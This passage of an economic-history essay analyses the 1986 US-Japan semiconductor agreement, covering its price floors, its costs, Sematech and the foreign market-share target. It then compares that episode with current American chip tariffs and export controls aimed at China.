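| 1988 | 315 |
| 1989 | 383 |

Most of the fall in spending came during the slump, before MITI began telling firms to cut output. A chip plant takes a year or more to build, so the low spending of 1985 and 1986 would probably have left DRAMs scarce in 1988 even without an agreement. MITI's guidance made the shortage worse, and the producers may have learned from that guidance how to prolong it.

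### Who gained and who paid

Market analysts put Japanese producers' profits on the newer 1M DRAM at $1.2 billion in 1988. Baldwin (1994) points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that Japanese firms accounted for about 90 percent of memory production, so any policy that guaranteed high memory profits mostly enriched them. The price floor did not apply inside Japan, where long-term contract prices hardly changed, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their American competitors.

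Texas Instruments and Micron, the last American merchant DRAM producers, both did well. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988. The South Korean firms Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which had just entered the business, were outside the agreement, so they could sell at the higher world price without holding back output.

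American computer makers lost the most, since they bought far more chips than Micron and Texas Instruments sold. A rough calculation that Irwin cites suggests the agreement eliminated one job in computer manufacturing for every job it saved in DRAMs. According to Tech Monitor, the US military was the agreement's loudest supporter among chip users because it feared depending on imports of key chips.

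### What it cost American buyers

The best-known estimate of the cost is in Hufbauer and Elliott's *Measuring the Costs of Protection in the United States* (1994). The book puts the gain in American chip employment at about 2,300 jobs. Irwin reports its figures as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. A course table by the economist Jim Whitney gives matching figures in more detail.

| Who gained or lost | $ million |
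|---|---|
| American buyers' loss | 1,231 |
| American producers' gain | 260 |
| Foreign producers' gain | 835 |
| Loss that was nobody's gain | 136 |

Buyers lost well over $500,000 per job, compared with an average of $168,000 for the 21 highly protected American sectors in Whitney's table. About two-thirds of what buyers lost went abroad, whereas an import tariff would have left much of that money with the US Treasury.

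These numbers come from a textbook calculation. Whitney lists imports of $4,185 million, a price 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and a 25 percent drop in the quantity imported. The transfer to foreign producers is the extra that buyers paid for these imports, 4,185 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or $837 million. At the lower price, the same chips would have cost $3,348 million and buyers would have imported $4,464 million worth, so the missing imports come to $1,116 million. Buyers would have gained between almost nothing and 25 percent of the lower price on each missing chip, so the loss is ½ × 0.25 × 1,116, or about $140 million.

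The results therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption that the agreement raised prices by 25 percent. If computer demand caused most of the price rise and the agreement added only 10 percent, the transfer abroad falls to about $380 million. The estimate also covers only one year. Whitney's table lists 1989 in a column meant for the first year of protection, but the price floors began in 1986, so 1989 is probably the year Hufbauer and Elliott measured. Multiplying the estimate by five would be wrong because prices changed greatly over the agreement's life. The job figure excludes jobs lost at computer makers, and the calculation omits the value of keeping two American DRAM producers in business and of extra chip sales in Japan.

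### Why American firms stayed out of DRAMs

Despite high prices, none of the American firms that had left DRAMs returned. They had good reasons to stay out. Growth in memory chips slowed from almost 15 percent a year in 1984–88 to about 7 percent in 1988–92, while sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20 percent a year. Microprocessors are also hard to copy, so Intel could charge well above what they cost to make. A firm returning to DRAMs would have had to pay for a new plant and then compete with Japanese and Korean companies that were further along the learning curve.

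In June 1989 six companies, including Intel, AMD and Hewlett-Packard, put up $50,000 each to start a joint DRAM producer called U.S. Memories. Each owner had to buy a share of the output equal to half its share of the equity, so even with every share sold, only half of production would have guaranteed buyers. Apple and Sun Microsystems would not commit to future purchases, and the venture collapsed in January 1990 without enough money, although IBM had supported it. Export prices of Japanese chips had levelled off for a while but were falling again towards the end of 1989, which made a promise to buy from an untried supplier much less attractive.

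### Sematech

The government was meanwhile subsidising chip manufacturing research through Sematech, a consortium founded in 1987. Its members made up about 80 percent of the American industry, according to *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019). *Between Promise and Performance* (2019) describes how it worked. The Defense Department paid roughly $100 million a year and mostly let the members run the consortium. Each company contributed 1 percent of its sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and sent staff to a shared plant in Austin, Texas. The members shared the results. Foreign firms could not join until 1996, the year federal funding ended.

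Writers generally judge Sematech more kindly than the price floors. Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong (2025), in *Chips in Japan*, call it pivotal and give much of the credit to its first chief executive, Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel. They also say Noyce ended its government funding, which cannot be right, because he died in 1990. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is more cautious and notes that many factors lay behind the American recovery. It puts the total federal subsidy at $870 million. Hufbauer and Elliott estimate that American chip buyers lost more than that in one year, and the subsidy paid for research at American firms. But nobody can say how the industry would have done without it, and American firms were moving into microprocessors anyway.

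### The GATT ruling

The European Community's complaint reached a GATT panel in 1987. Japan argued that its forecasts and warnings were just advice that companies could ignore. But in March 1988 the panel ruled that the monitoring of exports to third countries broke GATT's Article XI, which bans government limits on the quantity of exports. Michael Smith, the deputy US trade representative, said the key finding concerned Japan's measures "in their totality" (Los Angeles Times, *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*). The panel did not find that the market-access provisions discriminated against Europeans.

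SUNS (1988), a Geneva trade bulletin, reported that Japan's ambassador disputed the panel's view of the forecasts but promised to comply. A year later, Japan said it would collect prices on third-country sales only after the chips had left the country, according to *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989). By then the shortage had caused most of its damage. After winning the case, Europe negotiated its own minimum prices with Japan in 1989.

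### The computer makers' revolt

American computer companies had complained about chip prices since 1986, but they had no lobby of their own to match the SIA. After the 1988 shortage, the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed one, the Computer Systems Policy Project. Its first task was to oppose extending the agreement. The new trade representative, Carla Hills, had also criticised the 20 percent figure as "managed trade".

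USTR told the two lobbies to settle their differences themselves, and they did so in October 1990. They called the price floors a "success" and asked for them to end. In return, the computer makers accepted a target of a 20 percent foreign share of the Japanese market by the end of 1992, a year later than the original date. They had little objection to such a target as long as any sanctions fell on others.

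In June 1991, the governments signed a new five-year agreement on almost the same terms. It had no price floors, though Japanese firms had to keep cost data ready in case of a new dumping complaint. The 20 percent figure moved from the secret letter into the public text, with a statement that it was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor".

### How the foreign share reached 20 percent

Foreign firms held 13.6 percent of the Japanese market in late 1989 and 13.4 percent in early 1991. In March 1992 the SIA warned that the new agreement was close to failure. In the last quarter of 1992 the foreign share reached 20.2 percent, which almost nobody had expected.

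The weak Japanese economy helped raise the foreign share. If Japanese companies buy fewer chips overall and cut back mainly on domestic ones, that share rises even without extra foreign sales. Others suggested that Japan needed more of the chips Americans made best, such as Intel's 486 processor. Irwin finds little support for this in figures for individual products, and Flamm also concluded that foreign firms had gained share mostly within product lines. Irwin gives more weight to MITI, which surveyed companies about their purchasing plans, and to American firms' larger presence in Japan. Sony and some other firms that did not make most of their own chips had bought over 20 percent of their supply from Americans before 1986, so the big integrated companies had room to buy more.

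In *Time Series Properties of Japanese Semiconductor Imports*, Parsons (1998) tested statistically whether the agreement affected Japan's chip imports, which Parsons says no earlier study had done. Parsons fitted a trend line to the logarithm of those imports from 1980 to 1996 and let the slope change in 1986, when the governments signed the agreement. The slope became significantly steeper. A separate test on monthly data from 1988 found another increase at the start of 1993. Japan's total imports showed no such change at either date, which is evidence against the rise in chip imports being just part of a general rise in imports after the yen strengthened.

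The results are weaker than they sound. Parsons could reject the possibility that chip imports wandered at random, with no fixed trend, at the 10 percent level but not at 5 percent. The long series also covered more than integrated circuits but was adjusted for inflation using their fast-falling prices, which exaggerates growth. The same method found no break in chip prices, although it could not handle a series that levels off and then falls again, as export prices did. And because Parsons chose the dates in advance, the test shows that chip imports grew faster around the time of the agreement, not that the agreement was the cause. To show that, one would want to compare Japan with a similar market where no government was pressing buyers to choose foreign chips, but no such market existed.

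### Korea's offer and the end of the agreement

The Clinton administration, which took office in January 1993, praised the agreement as a model for other industries. That same month, South Korea proposed a very similar agreement. Micron had filed a dumping complaint against Korean DRAMs, and the Commerce Department's preliminary margins reached 87.4 percent for Samsung. If the United States suspended the case, Korean firms would monitor their export prices, and the Korean government would promise "demonstrable and measurable results" in buying American chips and equipment and cut its tariff on chips.

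American officials had said they wanted agreements of this kind, but they dropped the deal because Micron opposed it, preferring the duties, and no other American firm pushed for it. The Korean companies then handed over their cost data, and Samsung's dumping margin fell to 0.74 percent. Micron got very little protection, and the rest of the American industry lost a tariff cut in Korea.

The second agreement with Japan expired on 31 July 1996. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* had argued for that outcome.

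### Did it help the American industry?

Irwin's main criticism is that the price floors protected a product most American firms had already given up. The merchant firms' share of their home market kept falling, from about 83 percent in 1986 to 70 percent in 1992. Their worldwide share did stop falling in the mid-1980s, but growth in other products explains that better than higher DRAM prices do. Baldwin goes further, arguing that the floors hurt American industry more than Japanese industry because they were set without accounting for the learning curve.

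The agreement's defenders were more interested in access to Japan. Clyde Prestowitz, the former Commerce official, thought the main mistake was American reluctance to ask openly for a market share, because Japanese negotiators could always respond to vague requests without committing to anything specific. The economist Laura Tyson, who later chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, gave the agreement what Parsons calls "guarded praise". The SIA argued that 20 percent was a threshold, and that competition would be enough once Japanese buyers had got used to foreign suppliers.

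A Texas Instruments spokesman gave this some support in 1993, when he said that American firms were becoming part of the keiretsu, Japan's networks of affiliated companies. But the SIA quickly rejected the idea of giving up targets, and when the share slipped to about 18 percent that year, the US government demanded emergency talks. Japanese buyers were therefore under pressure for the whole ten years, and one cannot tell from the figures whether they would have kept buying without it. Even so, the case for the market target is much stronger than that for the price floors.

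### Did it cause Japan's decline?

Some Japanese politicians blame the agreement for the decline of Japan's chip industry. Japan Press Weekly's *US pressure leads to downfall of Japan’s semiconductor industry* (2022) reports a speech by the Communist lawmaker Tomoko Tamura that makes this argument. Japan's share of the world chip market fell from over 50 percent in the late 1980s to less than 10 percent in 2023.

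Foreign sales in Japan can explain only a small part of Japanese firms' loss of world market share. The foreign share of the Japanese market rose by about 12 percentage points between 1986 and late 1992, when it reached the target. Even if Japan had been half the world market, that increase would have reduced Japanese firms' world share by only about 6 of the more than 40 points they lost. American pressure would account for all 6 points only if it caused the whole increase.

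The price floors may have done more harm, by helping Korean firms enter the DRAM business. But Samsung and its Korean rivals also had strong state support and access to capital at home, and they overtook Japan in DRAMs only around 1998, seven years after the floors ended. In the meantime, Japanese firms had earned large profits that they could have invested freely.

Many Japanese firms put the money into more DRAMs. Parsons cites Sumita and Shin, who argue that the agreement led these firms to overinvest in DRAMs, which took about 60 percent of the industry's capital spending at the time. If so, the agreement hurt Japan partly by making its existing business too comfortable. Negrine and colleagues list other causes that had little to do with US policy. Japanese firms designed chips for mainframes while customers were buying cheap personal computers, and the crash of the early 1990s made it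 harder to borrow for new plants. They were also slow to adapt when the industry split into companies that design chips and foundries that make them. Some Japanese firms offered to manufacture for outside designers, but they asked for so much detail about the chips that customers feared their secrets would leak. Designers had less reason to worry about the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, because it could not sell chips under its own name.

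## How the episode is used in arguments about China

*Chip War* (2022), by the historian Chris Miller, came out a few days before the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Mak writes in *The 'Chip War' under Trump* that the book was required reading for officials carrying out the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip plants. Miller's version of the contest with Japan has therefore reached the people who make policy on China.

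### Miller's account of the agreement

The 1986 agreement set minimum prices, and MITI denied giving any firm a quota. Miller mistakenly writes that Japan agreed to "put quotas on its exports of DRAM chips". The error does not change who gained, because exporters collect the higher price under either system.

Miller attributes South Korea's rise to the Korean state and to American chipmakers, which were happy to help Korean firms undercut the Japanese. Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-Chul, decided to enter the business in February 1983, three years before the agreement. The economist Chad Bown gives the agreement more weight. In *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war* (2020), he estimates that Korea's share of American chip imports rose from about 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, after the squeeze on Japanese supply. A change in customs categories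 between those years makes the size of the increase uncertain. The two accounts are compatible, because Samsung was already in the market and high prices made it easier to stay.

Miller blames Japan's later decline on overinvestment, arguing that cheap, government-backed capital encouraged firms to focus on output more than profit. Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from 90 percent in the late 1980s to 20 percent by 1998. In a 2023 interview with Noahpinion (*Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*), he added that hardly any of the Japanese firms made money. That cannot be right for the years just after the agreement, when they earned large profits on DRAMs.

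Kenneth Flamm, the economist who studied the DRAM shortage, disputes Miller's explanation of the American recovery. In a review of *Chip War*, Flamm (2024) finds it implausible to credit Micron's entry into memory chips for the recovery, because microprocessors and other non-memory products supplied most of the growth in American sales in the 1990s. Miller came closer to Flamm's view in the interview, when he said American firms had realised they were better off making chips whose software protected them from price competition.

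Miller does not recommend the agreement as a model. He told Noahpinion that governments should not imagine they can "collectively manage the chip industry". The 1986 agreement was a thorough attempt to do so. He applies the lesson of Japan mostly to Beijing, which he thinks is repeating Japan's mistake of chasing market share. In 2025 he told Mak that chip tariffs were reasonable up to a point but could make AI chips too expensive. He also called the CHIPS Act "a big deal" and wanted export controls to focus on the most advanced chips.

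### How the two disputes differ

The US dispute with China involves the same industry as the earlier one with Japan and a similar complaint about state-backed competitors, but the United States now has a quite different aim.

| | Japan, 1986–91 | China, export controls since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Military ally | Military rival |
| What Washington restricted | Cheap chips coming in | Advanced chips and chipmaking tools going out |
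| Main purpose | Raise American chipmakers' sales | Protect telecom networks from Huawei, then slow China's military and AI development |
| Source of leverage | Access to the American market | Tools and software that foreign chipmakers need |
| Who had to enforce it abroad | The Japanese government | Allied governments and their companies |
| American chipmakers | Asked for action | Opposed the early controls |

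American chipmakers changed their position because China had become a major customer. By 2020, Bown reports, companies in China provided more than a third of the industry's revenue. In 1985, some American firms already depended on Japanese customers in a similar way. Makers of chipmaking equipment opposed the SIA's petition, and one official said that only Japanese orders kept them in business.

By 2019, closing the American market to foreign chips had also become a much weaker threat. The United States took 27 percent of the world's chip imports in 1995 but only 5 percent in 2019, while China's share rose from 1 to 23 percent, though these figures leave out chips that arrive inside finished computers and phones. Export controls instead use American strength as a supplier. When Washington restricted chip sales to Huawei in 2019, Huawei bought chips from Taiwan and South Korea. The United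 States then threatened to deny those countries' chipmakers American tools and software unless they also stopped selling to Huawei. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* identifies 11 types of advanced equipment in the October 2022 rules for which no foreign substitute existed.

The most important difference between the 1986 agreement and export controls on China is enforcement. Japanese chipmakers could profit from obeying MITI, because lower output raised their prices, and it still took tariffs to make them comply. Chinese firms gain nothing from obeying American export controls, and Beijing helps them evade the controls. Washington needs companies in other countries to refuse sales, which Toshiba Machine failed to do. The Toshiba-Kongsberg case is therefore a closer precedent for export controls than the chip agreement, which is more relevant to tariffs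 and production targets.

### Can state pressure save a chip industry?

Clyde Prestowitz, the former Commerce official, thought the United States should have asked openly for a share of Japan's market. Howard Lutnick, the current Commerce Secretary, has publicly given a figure for American-made chips' share of the US market. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* reports that he said in December 2026 that they would come to supply half of domestic consumption, compared with less than 2 percent when Donald Trump took office.

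Lutnick's 50 percent target depends on where a chip is made, while the 20 percent figure in the side letter depended on who owned the company selling it. An Nvidia processor made at a TSMC plant in Taiwan would have counted as a foreign sale in Japan, but it does not count toward Lutnick's target. MITI could raise the foreign share by pressing Japanese buyers, but Lutnick needs companies to build plants, which takes years, and then needs customers for the chips.

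Paul Nadeau, in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, argues that American innovation and the collapse of Japan's bubble economy decided the contest, rather than the agreements with Japan. That fits the growth of microprocessors, but it may give the government too little credit. Flamm points to Sematech's role in a later effort to coordinate research across the industry, which cut the time between generations of chipmaking equipment from three years to two. After 1994, chip prices fell at unprecedented rates and the American share of the world market recovered. The timing supports Flamm, though it cannot separate Sematech's contribution from everything else American firms were doing. If he is right, the best evidence that a government can help its chip industry comes from shared research rather than the price floors or the tariffs.

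### Tariffs and the companies that buy chips

Irwin uses the agreement as a warning because it raised the price of some chips so steeply that computer makers forced the government to drop the price floors in 1991. Bown adds that some Japanese firms spent the extra profits on research and equipment for the next generation of chips, so American buyers in effect financed the companies the agreement was meant to restrain.

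The Trump administration's first broad action on chips avoided most of these costs. In a proclamation dated 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced computing chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which concerns threats to national security. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among them. Imports for American data centres are exempt, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the affected goods as ones not intended for use in the United States.

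Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid little or none of the tariff on the $143.2 billion of computers they brought into the United States in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have been about $36 billion. Reagan's 1987 tariffs also left out chips, to avoid hurting American computer makers.

The data-centre exemption may not last. A review that could end it was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In September, Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect to, The Korea Times (2026) reported. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) describes a further proposal, first reported by Politico, to tax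 products that contain chips, possibly including laptops, game consoles and servers.

The price floors help explain why officials might want to tax finished products. The floors raised the price of chips in the United States but not of imported computers, which gave American computer makers a reason to move production abroad. A tariff on imported computers removes that incentive. It also makes data centres more expensive, and the companies building them have far more money for lobbying than the computer makers of 1986 did. Even some of Trump's supporters worry about chip tariffs. In *Trump needs a smarter play on chip tariffs*, Bucci (2026) argues that Trump's trade policy has worked but that broad chip tariffs risk raising defence costs and helping China.

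Supporters of the tariffs can answer part of Irwin's warning. Tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, whereas most of the money from the price floors went to foreign producers. Tariff relief for companies that build in the United States also gives foreign firms a reason to invest there, which the floors did not. The relief may still be too small. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Ma that even higher tariffs might not cover the long-term cost of moving production to America. Xiang is not a neutral judge, but TSMC's chief financial officer also complained in July of "physical constraints" in Arizona, including a shortage of construction workers.

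### Japanese money for plants in New York

On 14 October 2026 GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips for other firms, announced that Japan would put up to $21 billion into two new plants in Malta, New York. The money comes from the $550 billion Japan pledged to invest under its trade deal with the Trump administration. The US government and Japanese interests will jointly own the plants, and GlobalFoundries will run them for a fee, according to *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* (Dina, 2026). The government's stake in GlobalFoundries will rise from 3 to 7 percent. *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company will now spend the federal money it received under Biden's programme on other chip manufacturing projects.

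In 1986 the US and Japanese governments declared that they would avoid programmes causing "inordinate increases" in chip capacity, but they are now paying for new capacity together. Reagan threatened to close the American market to get higher prices and more purchases in Japan, and Trump used the same threat to get plants in the United States. American chip buyers should prefer Trump's version, since extra capacity tends to lower prices.

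The new plants will need committed buyers. U.S. Memories, the failed joint DRAM venture, lacked them, partly because Apple would not promise to buy from it. GlobalFoundries has named Apple and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas as early customers. The first plant should open in 2029. The partners will decide on the second before the end of 2028, and GlobalFoundries' chief executive says they will build it only if there is enough demand. The plants will make chips for cars, industrial systems and communications networks, and will do little to reduce American dependence on Taiwan for the most advanced processors.

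### Allies and export controls

In *The Return of Export Controls*, published in January 2023, Bown (2023) uses the Toshiba-Kongsberg case to criticise the controls that the United States had imposed on China three months earlier without its allies. Investigations in 1987 uncovered further offenders in other allied countries, and Congress responded by threatening future violators with import bans and lawsuits for damages. Bown sees a flaw in this approach because CoCom could add a product to its list only if every member agreed, and harsher penalties would make governments less willing to list their own companies' products. The Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could find out how much harm the new penalties would do.

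Within a week of Bown's article, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the controls, as Fortune (2023) reported. Japan then restricted exports of 23 items, and Light Reading reported that China's Commerce Ministry called this "an abuse" of export controls. So American diplomacy could get allied cooperation after all, but did not end the allies' trade with China. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* reported in December 2024 that the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron was earning 45 percent of its revenue in China. If Chinese DRAM makers escaped the new American controls because of Japanese pressure, Japan was protecting its toolmakers' customers, much as American toolmakers had tried to do in 1985.

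Mastanduno and co-authors (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, expect these conflicts to get worse. They argue that lists of controlled goods tend to grow because so much technology has both civilian and military uses. In the 1970s the Pentagon moved from controlling finished products towards controlling the knowledge needed to make them, which was much harder to separate from ordinary trade. The present controls have also grown. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, notes that American guidance in May 2026 clarified how licensing rules apply to companies with headquarters in China but operations elsewhere. Park wants Washington to offset some of the losses that controls impose on allied economies. But in 2025 Washington did the opposite with South Korea when it withdrew the "validated end user" status that had made it easier for Samsung and SK Hynix to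 equip their plants in China, and shares in both companies fell, according to Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers' exports*.

The best reply to the CoCom comparison is that some of today's machines are much easier to watch. Toshiba Machine got its milling machines to Leningrad by misdescribing them on a licence application. Miller told Noahpinion that only dozens of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, are made each year, and that each one fills several aeroplanes and needs the manufacturer's staff on site. A company could hardly sell one in secret. Chips are easier to hide, and in 1986 smugglers drove DRAMs over the border in car boots. Miller also pointed out to Mak that people can use a data centre in another country without moving any chips.

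### Have the controls held China back?

The Cold War evidence on export controls is unclear. Mastanduno and co-authors cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years, but they think the Soviet economy's inability to use foreign technology well probably mattered more. Flamm accuses Miller of inconsistency for considering the effect of controls on the Soviet Union overstated while calling controls on China potentially devastating.

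Miller could defend the distinction. Flamm describes CIA reports that the Soviet Union imported enough chipmaking equipment to meet its military needs, at very high cost, while civilian industry faced shortages. Training large AI models takes huge numbers of advanced processors, so a small protected supply for the military would not be enough. But China is far better than the Soviet Union was at building on the technology it gets.

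On the evidence so far, China has advanced but remains behind. Eiki Tagami's *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* (Institute of Geoeconomics, 2026) says that China was reportedly mass-producing 7-nanometre chips by 2023 with older lithography machines. Reports in December 2025 said China had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. In *Chip War*, Miller had guessed that this might take a decade. But a prototype does not have to run all day in a factory, and Miller expected reliability to be the hardest part.

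Chinese AI chips still trail Nvidia's H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best chip. Tagami reports that the newer B300 has more than twice the H200's performance and that the Rubin generation could reach 3.5 to 5 times the B300's. Rubin would then have at least seven times the H200's performance. In 2025 Miller told Mak that China's production capacity was also badly constrained.

Lincicome (2026), in *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China*, concludes that American restrictions since 2018 have done little to change China's course while costing American companies and consumers a lot. That seems too strong for the most advanced chips, where China is still far behind and lack of foreign tools is an obvious reason. It is more convincing for Huawei, which has recovered since commentators called it "crippled" after the first controls. Nobody can say how far China would have got with free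 access to foreign tools.

Critics also argue that controls push China to make everything itself. Miller answers that Beijing had adopted this goal by 2014, long before the controls. That answer is incomplete, because controls can still help China reach the goal. Korea's Samsung also had its plan before the 1986 agreement, but the shortage that followed let it sell to more customers at higher prices. Controls on foreign tools can do the same for Chinese toolmakers by leaving Chinese chip plants with nobody else to buy from.

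In 2023, Miller thought American policy had found a "sweet spot" where controls slowed China but China still spent billions on American chips. That balance has been hard to maintain. China tightened its controls on rare earth minerals in 2025, and the United States then allowed conditional sales of the H200 chip. According to Tagami, Beijing has reportedly limited the chip's use to government-controlled applications, apparently because it does not want Chinese firms to depend on American chips. American chipmakers complained about a "buy Japan" policy in the 1980s with much weaker evidence.

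### Does Washington cut down every challenger?

Some Chinese and Japanese critics see American chip policy as a way to weaken any country that gets too good at making chips. Tomoko Tamura, the Japanese Communist lawmaker, blames American pressure for the downfall of Japan's chip industry. Chinese officials and commentators make a related charge about current policy, without necessarily mentioning 1986. Ma quotes Xiang calling the planned tariffs "essentially industrial protectionism". A Chinese government spokesperson said in January 2026 that Washington was trying to hollow out Taiwan's competitive industries.

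Some history supports this argument. Japan's alliance with the United States did not protect it in 1986. Bown recounts that Korean and Taiwanese firms were the next targets. In 1997 Micron brought a dumping case against memory chips from Taiwan, and the United States imposed duties of more than 90 percent that lasted until 2002.

But Micron started these cases to protect its own business. At about the same time, the Justice Department was investigating DRAM makers for conspiring to keep prices too high, at the expense of American computer companies. Samsung paid a fine of $300 million. A government planning to destroy foreign chipmakers would not have accused them of charging both too little and too much, or signed an agreement that made Japanese firms so much money in 1988.

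Nadeau answers the comparison with Japan in the usual way, by saying that Japan never had China's military ambitions. He also admits that the October 2022 controls are hard to confine to military technology, because China deliberately combines its civilian and military industries. Biden's officials had decided that staying ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to hold China back. The Reagan administration never set out to hold Japan back, so the critics' description fits American policy towards China better than it fits the 1986 agreement.
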